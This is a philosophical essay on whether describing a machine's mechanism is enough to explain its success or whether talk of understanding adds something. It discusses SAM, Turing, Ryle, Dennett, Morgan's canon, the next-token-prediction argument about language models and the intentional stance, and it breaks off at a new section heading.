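# Understanding and Mechanism in Explaining Intelligent Machines

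## The question and the terms it uses

Computer programs now translate, write software and prove theorems. When people do these things, we explain their success by saying that they understand the language or the subject. Because people build machines, we can also explain a machine's success by describing its parts and how they work together. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades about how the two explanations relate. Some hold that once the mechanism is fully described, there is nothing left to explain. Others think we need to talk about understanding to explain something that description leaves out, and still others think it depends on what the mechanism is like.

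SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program built by a group at Yale University in the 1970s, is a useful small example because we know how it worked. It read short stories about restaurants and answered questions about them. *What Makes Sam Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) reproduces a session. In the story, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. He orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", although the story contains no sentence about eating. When asked whether John enjoyed it, SAM answered "Probably." When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it answered that no, the hostess did.

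One explanation is that SAM understood the story. Its designers, Schank and Abelson (1975), described it in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* as "capable of using scripts to understand". The other explanation describes how SAM used its scripts, which are stored outlines of what normally happens in familiar situations. SAM matched the story's sentences to events in its restaurant script and filled the gaps from the script, producing a chain of states and actions, each leading to the next. The script puts eating between ordering and tipping, so the chain included John eating what he ordered. To answer why-questions, SAM used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top, steps such as ordering and paying below it, and minor acts such as getting a menu below those. It followed a rule to move from the act in question to the next goal, so it answered that the hostess gave John a menu "so John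 could order". The remark about the hostess came from another rule, that the variable part of an event is more interesting than the expected part. Every diner gets a menu, but who hands it over varies, so SAM treated the question as being about who gave John the menu.

The two explanations lead us to expect different things. Lehnert also discusses a story in which the waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. A person who understands restaurants can suggest that John must not have known it was dropped. SAM had no method for working this out, because the accident lies outside the script. Somebody who knew only that SAM "understands restaurant stories" would have expected it to explain John's behavior, while somebody who knew the mechanism would not. This counts against a loose description of SAM, but less against the general idea that machines can understand, since a defender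 can reply that SAM understood little.

### Three questions

The question "Does the program need understanding to do this?" combines three questions. The first, about production, is whether anything that lacked understanding could behave this way. The second, about explanation, is whether we have to mention understanding to explain the behaviour. The third, about possession, is whether this machine in fact understands.

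Whether something has understanding is a separate question from whether understanding is needed to produce its behavior or to explain it. Suppose a schoolgirl who knows her times tables by heart says that seven eights are fifty-six. She understands multiplication and could lay out seven rows of eight counters to prove it. But she answered from memory, and a classmate who had learned the tables as a chant would have given the same answer. She didn't need her understanding to produce the answer, and we don't need it to explain the answer. Now suppose a spectator who can't see a chess program's code predicts its moves well by saying that it knows the rook is undefended. The spectator has no better explanation available, but it remains open whether the program literally knows anything. Or suppose that only a creature with understanding could hold an open-ended conversation. A physiologist with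 a complete account of a speaker's brain might still explain every word the speaker said without using the verb "understand". The parties dispute whether the physiologist would have missed something.

A related question is whether a program can explain how people think. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the thought experiment of a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules. It took the Yale programs as its example and separated two claims made for them: that the machine literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. Searle rejected both, but a reader could accept either alone, since a machine might understand in a way quite unlike ours, and a program might model human thought without thinking.

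Competence is reliable success at a class of tasks, whatever produces it. In this sense, SAM was competent with ordinary restaurant visits. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that cognitive scientists often use the word more strictly, for an underlying capacity that performance is only fallible evidence of. In that stricter sense, a program that succeeds by a shallow trick has no competence. This report uses the broader sense because it leaves open what produces the success. An algorithm is a procedure whose steps are so exact that following them takes no judgement. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Such an explanation often includes an algorithm, but the two differ, because the same algorithm can run on machines with quite different parts.

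An attribution is a statement that a system believes, wants, knows or understands something. People readily make attributions, even about simple devices. Searle's examples are that the door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" and that the thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle thinks we talk this way because tools are extensions of our own purposes, and that it doesn't show that doors know anything. Hardly anyone disagrees about doors, but it is hard to say what, if anything, would make such a statement literally true.

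### Four senses of "understand"

Part of the difficulty lies in the verb, which has at least four senses.

In one sense, understanding something means being able to use and apply it. A person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it properly in many situations, and a mechanic understands engines if she can repair one she has never seen before.

Understanding can also mean grasping how things connect, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have mostly had this sense in mind. Jonathan Kvanvig, in a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), describes it as grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, tries to say what the word "grasp" adds. Grimm imagines getting into an old Volkswagen and finding all the gauges dead. The mechanic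 blames a bad ignition switch. The driver now has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but still has no idea how a switch could do that. More testimony would not be enough by itself. A student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word and still fail to see how the theorem depends on the steps. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm suggests that what is missing is the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, to anticipate how a change in one factor would alter another. Alison Hills makes a similar point with a moral example. I can believe on somebody's authority that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. Hills thinks I lack "cognitive control" over the relationship, the ability to draw a range of inferences from it.

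These accounts make the grasp of connections look much like an ability, but a particular one that a person can lack while having many others. For example, someone may drive well for forty years without knowing what the ignition switch does.

In a third sense, to understand is to grasp meaning, or know what a word or sentence is about. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, calls one part of this referential understanding. Someone who understands the word "tree" in this way can connect it with something in the world. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "class 949". The number itself has no connection to fruit, so if the label means strawberry, that is arguably because the training pictures with that label showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind.

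The fourth sense is the feeling that something has fallen into place. Of the four, it is the least reliable sign of the others. Grimm describes someone who finds a warm refrigerator with its cord unplugged and thinks he understands why it stopped, when in fact it had short-circuited and somebody had pulled the plug for fear of fire. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. That seems right for refrigerators and helicopters, but less obviously right for grief or love. A mother who tells her daughter that she does not yet know what love is means that the girl has not lived through something.

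Whether SAM understood depends on the sense of the word. It could use its knowledge of restaurants, within limits. It had some connections, in the chain and the goals, but could answer very few what-if questions. People disagree about whether the symbol for lobster meant lobster to the program or only to its programmers, but nobody supposes that SAM felt anything.

A related problem is how to distinguish what would make it true that a machine understands from what would merely be evidence that it does. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air friction. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%.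 One scientist, Dr Benchmark, takes performance to be at least part of understanding and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Another, Dr Decode, accepts all the same facts but treats the scores as indirect evidence, and prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, while the table contains only instances of that relation.

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, which says that understanding consists in having the right things inside. Dr Benchmark's account is ability-based. The two accounts are closer than the example suggests, because an ability is broader than a test score. If both programs are given a time that is not in the table, EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP returns nothing, so a supporter of the ability-based account can prefer EQUATION too. The model-based account also has a difficulty, because we would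 hesitate to say that a man understands gravitation if he constantly misapplied Newton's law, even if a brain scan found the law correctly encoded in his head.

One can add a requirement about history or experience to either account. Epistemologists also disagree over the historical requirement. Kvanvig describes a reader who learns why the Comanche dominated the southern plains from an accurate book, when most other books on the subject are full of errors. For Kvanvig, the reader's luck rules out knowledge but not understanding, because understanding depends on how the reader puts true information together. Grimm answers with the case of Albert, whose coffee somebody has drugged. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping a table and knocking over a vase, and by coincidence this is really happening in front of him. He is right about the cause and how it connects to the fall, but Grimm denies that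 he understands why the vase fell. If Grimm is right, nobody can settle whether a machine understands by looking only at its present state, because how it got into that state also matters.

Chen and colleagues also recommend specifying which system and subject matter a claim is about. "Do language models understand language?" could be about a whole class of designs, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. English syntax and the meanings of English words are different subject matters, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the other.

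### Descartes and Leibniz

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes gave two tests for telling a machine from a human being. The first is language. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but thought it inconceivable that a machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer" to anything people might say to it, as even the most stupid human being can. The second is range of action. A machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because each action needs its own arrangement of parts, whereas reason is a universal instrument that works in every situation. Descartes thought that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life.

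The argument is that nothing without reason can produce this behaviour, so whatever produces it has reason. This was a bold prediction about what engineers could not build, and for language it now looks poor. Millière and Buckner note that language models converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short versions of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. One can respond by granting that the machines have reason or by giving up the claim that the behaviour requires it. Descartes's own premises favour the first response.

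Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued from explanation instead. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he asks us to imagine a machine that thinks, senses and perceives, enlarged in proportion until we can walk into it as into a mill. Inside we find "only parts that push one another", and nothing to explain a perception. He concludes that we should look for perception in simple substances, which have no parts, and not in machines. Leibniz grants for the sake of argument that the machine perceives, and objects that inspecting it does not explain its perception.

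The strength of the argument depends on a premise that the mill example does not supply. Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* (2014), traces this premise to a principle Leibniz held as early as 1669, that a body has no property whose cause does not follow from its nature. Given this principle, if shape, size and motion cannot explain perception, then no purely mechanical thing perceives. Without it, the mill might still perceive even if its mechanism could not explain how. The visitor may also simply lack imagination. Stewart Duncan reads the passage as a plain appeal to what we cannot conceive, but Leibniz wrote elsewhere that failing to conceive something does not prove it impossible. Lodge therefore looks for a positive reason why mechanism cannot explain perception, and suggests that it may be unity. A perception, as Leibniz defines it, represents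 many things in one undivided subject, whereas a machine is always a collection of parts. On that reading, the argument is not especially about felt experience, since Leibniz thought that many perceptions are unconscious.

### How a language model works

The dispute now centres on language models, which work by arithmetic. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that has learned to predict how a text continues. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers, each of which multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A step called attention lets the numbers for one token take in information from earlier tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" can take in information from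 "class". The weights stay the same from one text to the next. The values calculated along the way, called activations, differ with every input. The network then gives a probability for each possible next token, based on all the tokens so far. The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

A network's weights are set by training rather than written by hand. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good responses to requests and then on people's rankings of its answers. They also train recent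 models on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens. It is a fallacy because later training has other aims, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Saying that a model predicts the next token is also not yet a mechanistic explanation, since it describes the task but not how the network performs it. Lehnert could point to the part of the script that produced "Lobster", whereas the developers of a language model can print out every weight and still have to discover by experiment what procedure those weights carry out.

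## The case that a mechanistic account is enough

Some people hold that we have explained a machine's behaviour once we know what its parts do and how they work together, and that saying the machine understands adds nothing to the explanation. Some of them conclude that a machine whose mechanism we can describe has no understanding. Others think that understanding, in people as well as machines, consists of mechanisms, so a full description of the right mechanism already describes understanding.

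### Turing changes the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He argued that if the answer to the original question depended on how people ordinarily use the words, we should settle it with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

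The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample questions, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would reveal it. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

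Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play this game badly, just as a man would play badly if he had to pass for a machine. He therefore did not define thinking as success in the game. But he called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without anyone objecting.

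The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing calls this the argument from consciousness. He replies that if the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing, none of us can be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

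Turing also points out that we already question pupils to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it parrot-fashion. He imagines questioning a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody would like the comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call such a machine "an easy contrivance".

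These questions test whether the machine grasps how things connect, and it does well. But Jefferson wanted the sonnet to come from emotion, so he was asking about feeling and causes. We can't tell from a good answer about Christmas where the sonnet came from. Turing grants that there is some mystery about consciousness, but doubts that we have to solve it before answering his question. He seems right about that, but Jefferson's question remains unanswered.

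Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do something impressive earns the machine little credit. Listeners tend to think that the method, because it must be mechanical, "is really rather base". They assume that intelligent behaviour must have an intelligent source.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had attacked that idea the year before in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle, who was writing about people, opposed the view that acting intelligently means first thinking about what to do and then doing it. On that view, a chess player's move is intelligent because she considered some principle, such as getting her king to safety early, and then applied it.

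But people can also consider principles well or badly. A chess player knows dozens of them, and a foolish player picks one that doesn't fit the position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thought, a player would have to think intelligently about which principle to consider, and before that about how to choose among principles, and so on without end, so she could never make a move. Since people do play chess intelligently, at least some intelligent acts have no intelligent act of thought before them. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are a modern example, since they calculate each word of the reasoning without first writing out reasons for choosing it.

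Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how a person acts. A good chess player notices threats, corrects her mistakes and copes with positions she hasn't met before. This is understanding in the sense of being able to use something.

The regress doesn't show that inner processes are unimportant. Chess players often think before they move, and they play better for it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1960s that such a regress ends if we can break an intelligent act down into steps so simple that they take no intelligence. Ryle would not have welcomed this, because he thought that words like "intelligent" describe what people can do and tend to do, not hidden machinery. Still, if Fodor is right, we should expect to find a "base" method at the bottom of any intelligent act.

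### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this into a general thesis. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), he calls it "competence without comprehension" and credits Charles Darwin and Turing with discovering it separately. Darwin described a process that has no comprehension yet produces organisms of great complexity. Dennett quotes an outraged Victorian critic, Robert MacKenzie Beverley, who complained that, if Darwin was right, one could build "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how. The thesis conflicts with our usual assumption that competence comes from comprehension, an assumption that leads us to frown on rote learning in schools.

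Turing's model was the human computer. Before there were electronic computers, "computers" were clerks, many of them women, who calculated tables for navigation and gunnery. Turing describes the clerk as following fixed rules from a book, with no authority to depart from them. He broke the clerk's steps into smaller ones until none required any understanding of arithmetic.

Dennett's example is telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, which is hard to do at a glance. A clerk could count the nines, but counting takes some grasp of number. Suppose the rule book instead tells her to write one number above the other, then cross out the first remaining digit in the top row and the first remaining digit in the bottom row. If the two digits differ, she writes "different" and stops. If they match, she repeats the step with the next two digits. If one row runs out before the other, she writes "different",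 and if both run out together, she writes "same". Here the bottom row is empty after ten rounds while the top row still has a nine in it, so she writes "different". She has to recognise a digit and a blank space, and remember which row she is on and which digit she has just crossed out, but she doesn't have to know that the marks are numbers. Her next action depends only on the mark in front of her and the little she remembers, so a machine with a reader, a pen and a few internal states can do her job.

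Dennett then builds back up from these simple steps. He says a computer's processor "sorta understands" an instruction to add two numbers, since it reliably adds them when it receives the instruction. A chess program, many levels higher, sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Engineers working at one level can rely on the parts below to do their small jobs without thinking about how. Dennett sees no sharp line above which true comprehension begins, even among people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says that he sorta understands "E=mc²". He thinks that enough competences, put together in the right way, amount to comprehension, so he is not a deflationist. In 2012 he thought that robots hadn't reached comprehension but were getting closer.

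One objection is that the clerk's rules came from somebody who understood arithmetic. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Dennett quotes, doubts that natural selection alone could produce algorithms able to judge other algorithms as we do. Dennett answers that a designer doesn't have to supply every improvement, because a machine can learn by changing some of its working rules while its basic rules stay the same. Language models support at least this part of his answer, since no programmer wrote the procedures they follow. Turing had already wanted his definition of a machine to include devices whose builders, using largely experimental methods, can't satisfactorily describe how the devices work.

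Dennett's thesis is persuasive about how competence arises. A competent thing may come from a process that understands nothing, and each of its parts may understand nothing either. But it doesn't follow that the thing itself understands nothing. Neither natural selection nor a neuron understands anything, yet natural selection produced Darwin, whose brain was made of neurons and who understood a great deal.

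### Morgan's canon

Even if a machine could do something without understanding, it might still understand. People reluctant to credit it with understanding often appeal to a rule from animal psychology. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by putting his head between the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched from the beginning and knew that Tony first lifted the latch by accident while looking out at the road, then took weeks to do it neatly. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

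Dennett follows a similar rule. According to Book Summaries' outline of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that we shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension if we can explain its competence without it. One of his examples is the piping plover, which lures predators away from its nest by pretending to be injured. Carolyn Ristau tested plovers with stuffed raccoons on remote-controlled toy buggies and found that the birds adjusted the display to cues such as where the predator was looking. This behavior is too flexible to be a simple reflex, but Dennett explains it as an evolved routine that responds to several features of the situation. The bird need not understand what the routine is for.

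In both cases, the lower explanation is a real rival to the higher one, because they lead us to expect different things. If somebody fits a different latch, Tony should not know what to do if he learned by trial and error, but should work it out fairly soon if he understood latches.

Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a language model because it isn't clear what the lower explanation is. The model does multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), but matrix multiplication isn't a lower faculty in the way that trial and error is lower than insight. Any faculty the model had, high or low, would consist of matrix multiplications. A deflationist might say that the arithmetic is still the simpler explanation, since we already accept that it takes place and understanding would be something extra. But writing the arithmetic out takes billions of numbers, while "it keeps track of who knows what"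 takes one line. Morgan himself didn't rest the canon on simplicity. He thought the higher explanation was often the simpler one, and that this was no reason to believe it.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and that here they aren't. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test is to say where Sally will look for it. Suppose a language model gives the right answer, the basket. If we explain this by the model's ability to work out what people believe, we should expect it to do well on other problems about belief. Matrix multiplication gives us no such expectation, because it would equally explain a wrong answer.

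A deflationist can reply that we should expect the model to fail when the details of the story change. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this expectation comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. That hypothesis is the proper counterpart of Morgan's trial and error, and it may be true of a given model on a given task. But it needs testing, and the fact that the model works by multiplying matrices is no evidence for it, because a model that could work out what people believe would multiply matrices too.

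### "It only predicts the next word"

The best-known modern argument for deflationism starts from how language models work and how developers train them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model's weights and its input fix its output.
2. Developers trained those weights only to predict text.
3. So the arithmetic and the training explain everything the model writes.
4. If we can explain everything a system does without mentioning understanding, we have no reason to say that it understands.
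5. So we have no reason to say that a language model understands.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human writing. If the model answers "Neil Armstrong", he doesn't mind people saying that it "knows" the answer, as long as they remember that this is shorthand. He doesn't take the word literally, partly because a bare language model can't check what it writes against the world and correct itself. He allows that the case changes when the model is part of a larger system with other sources of information.

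In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They wrote that a model's text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate or in any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that this argument was one part of a critique that also covered the size of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The phrase later became a general theory of what language models are.

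The numbered version is the one that people repeat, and its first premise needs a small correction. As Lin explains, the weights and the input fix only the probabilities, and a separate rule picks each token, either by taking the most likely one or by drawing at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The premise is true if we add that rule and the results of any random draws. The correction doesn't support the view that the model understands, since a random draw isn't an act of understanding.

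A bigger problem is the step from determining an output to explaining it. Turing describes a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table with a few entries shows what the wheel will do next in every case, and anyone who reads it fully knows how the device behaves. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester in 1950 had 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. A table for that machine exists in principle, but nobody could write it out or learn anything from reading it. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. People who assume this see no value in working the consequences out.

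The weights of a language model are like the Manchester table. We can use them to calculate what the model will write, but we usually have to run it again to find out what it would have written if the question had been slightly different. If understanding something means being able to say what would have happened had things been different, someone who has only the weights doesn't yet understand the model very well.

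The second premise is false of the models most people use, because developers train them further for other purposes. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged predictor. But a deflationist can easily restate the premise to say that developers trained the model only to produce text that scores well by some measure.

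The main difficulty remains that a training objective doesn't settle which mechanism a model learns. A trainer who rewarded only accurate predictions of how far an object falls could end up with either the program that uses a table of measurements or the one that uses an equation. Millière and Buckner describe a real example from English grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb are next to each other. Such text fits both the correct rule, that the verb agrees with its subject, and a cruder rule, that it agrees with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences with many words between subject and verb, the models followed the correct rule. Nobody could have learned this from the objective, because the models would have been trained to predict the next token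 whichever rule they learned.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "predicting the next token" is also a very general description. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is doing a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is drawing a conclusion. A model might produce either answer from memory or by a shortcut, but knowing that it was predicting a token doesn't tell us whether it did. Lin adds that when a program runs a model's output as commands and feeds back the results, the whole system can make decisions and carry them out, although each step is still next-token prediction.

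Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explaining a machine's behavior without appeal to understanding makes understanding superfluous only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Often they don't compete. A physiologist can explain why I reached for a glass by describing nerves and muscles, and most people would still accept that I reached for it because I was thirsty. Similarly, a language model might reason by doing arithmetic.

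Sometimes the explanations do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that if a model writes that it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain plausibly explains this completely, whether or not it feels anything. Reasoning about a familiar problem seems to me different only in degree, since a model can copy a well-known proof just as it can copy a complaint. The difference is large for new problems, because learning how people write about pain is enough to produce a convincing report of it, while getting new sums right reliably requires some way of doing sums.

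Bender and colleagues can avoid much of this by arguing that a model's history rules out understanding, not that understanding is superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is hard to show that a model has formed no picture of what people think and want, because such a picture would help it predict what they write, and later training rewards it for giving answers that people prefer. They also reply that it is disputed what history understanding requires. The objection could still be right despite these replies. If Grimm is right that a man who sees the truth only by a lucky hallucination doesn't understand it, then history can matter, and the question is whether learning from text is the wrong kind of history.

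### Would the argument also apply to brains?

Apart from any randomness, the state of your brain and the signals reaching it determine what you will say next. Natural selection shaped human brains according to how they affected survival and reproduction, and never selected for understanding as such. If facts like these mean that understanding explains nothing about a language model, they seem to mean the same about you. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the deflationist must either accept this result or say what makes people different.

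A few philosophers are willing to accept something like it. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of behaviour, probably a false one, which neuroscience could replace. Someone who agrees can consistently deny that language models understand, but the denial would apply to people too, so it would not identify a shortcoming specific to machines. Fodor thought this view required giving up far too much. He wrote that if it is never literally true that his wanting something causes him to reach for it, then nearly everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". Philosophers still argue over whether mental causes contribute anything when physical causes are sufficient, a problem called causal exclusion.

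Most deflationists would prefer to find a difference between brains and computers. One suggestion is that brains are continuous rather than digital. Turing agreed that a tiny change in a nerve impulse could have large effects, but he pointed out that some calculating machines of his day, called differential analysers, were continuous too. If asked for the value of pi, a differential analyser might give a slightly wrong answer. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell them apart. Nobody thinks a differential analyser understands pi, so being continuous doesn't seem to be what gives people understanding.

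Another suggestion is that we know from our own experience that we understand. That experience is a good reason to believe that we are conscious, and it doesn't depend on explaining anyone's behaviour. It is a weaker reason to believe that we grasp how things connect, because people can feel that they understand how a helicopter flies until they try to explain it. A deflationist could also follow Bender and colleagues and say that people, unlike language models, learned to speak by sharing thoughts with each other.

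Any of these might be the right place to draw the line. But anyone who draws it there is relying on a claim about experience or learning, and has to defend that claim. They can't defend it by pointing out that arithmetic determines what a language model writes, because human brains also have a mechanism, and people understand things.

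## The case that attributing understanding explains more

Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that we need words such as "believes", "wants" and "knows" even when we can describe the arithmetic inside a machine. They think these words let us predict and explain behaviour that we couldn't predict or explain from a description of the machine's parts. Most of them write about belief and knowledge, so it is unclear how much of their argument applies to understanding.

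### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

To predict the computer's reply from the physical stance, you find out its exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of your last move through every circuit. This would work in principle for anything the computer did, and it is the only stance that lets you predict a breakdown, such as the machine failing to reply because it is full of flood water. For an ordinary move, though, you would have far too many quantities to keep track of.

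From the design stance, you ignore what the computer is made of and assume that each part does its job. If you know that the program looks four moves ahead and scores each resulting position by counting the pieces, you can do the same on paper and get its exact move. But the calculation is very long, and your prediction will be wrong if a component fails. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

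From the intentional stance, you treat the program as a rational player. You assume that it wants to checkmate you and keep its own pieces, and that it knows the rules and the position. Then you ask what a player with those aims and knowledge would do. If your knight looks safe to capture, but taking it would lose the program a rook three moves later, you predict that the program will leave the knight alone because it knows it would lose the rook.

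Predicting a chess program's next move from the intentional stance takes a few seconds and no access to the code, but it is less accurate than tracing the code. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the intentional stance usually narrows the choice without identifying the move. It fails if a flaw in the design makes the program blunder. It also works badly if the program plays much better than you do. Today's programs are stronger than any human, so even a grandmaster often can't guess their next move, but a beginner can still predict that they won't give away a queen for nothing.

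In 1971 Dennett said that we could call the program's beliefs "belief-analogues" if we liked and our predictions would be the same. He didn't claim that the program really has beliefs. By 1981 he was claiming that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. The earlier claim is about how to explain behaviour, while the later one also makes whether the machine has beliefs depend on how well the explanation works.

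### What a perfect physicist would miss

An obvious reply is that we take the intentional stance only because we aren't clever enough to do without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict the stock market's closing figures days ahead by tracking particles, without supposing that anyone on Wall Street wants anything. Nozick worried that we would then have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as we are.

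Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not they care about it. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or that another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a Martian competing with a human to predict what happens next. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her tell her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and can't see how the human did it with so little information.

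Hilary Putnam had made a related point about explanation in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), using an example that doesn't involve minds. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. To explain this, we could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, work out every path the peg might take, and show that none leads through the round hole. Or we could say that both objects are rigid and that the peg's face, which measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner (15/16 × √2), is too wide for the one-inch round hole.

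Putnam thought the second explanation far better, and doubted that the first was an explanation at all, because it hides the few relevant facts among trillions of irrelevant ones. We can also use the second to work out what would have happened with other pegs. A steel peg of the same size would have stuck too. A peg with sides of 0.7 inches would have gone through, since its diagonal is just under an inch, and a soft rubber one might have squeezed through because it isn't rigid. With the list of particles, we would need a new calculation for each peg.

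This is a strong argument against the idea that the lowest level always explains best, but a weaker one for attributing minds. Rigidity and shape aren't mental properties, so someone who thinks a mechanistic explanation is enough can cite both. To explain the chess program, they can stop at the design stance, which already leaves out the particles.

Which stance explains more then depends on what we want to know. Suppose taking the knight would lead the program to lose its rook six moves later instead of three. Someone who knows that the program looks only four moves ahead will expect it to take the knight, while someone who assumes only that it wants to keep its rook will expect it to leave the knight alone. Here the design stance gives the better answer. Now suppose someone replaces the program with an equally good one that works on different principles. Our knowledge of the old design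 no longer helps, but we can still predict that the new program will leave the knight alone when the loss is three moves away. The intentional explanation applies to both programs because it relies only on what they have in common.

### Patterns in dots

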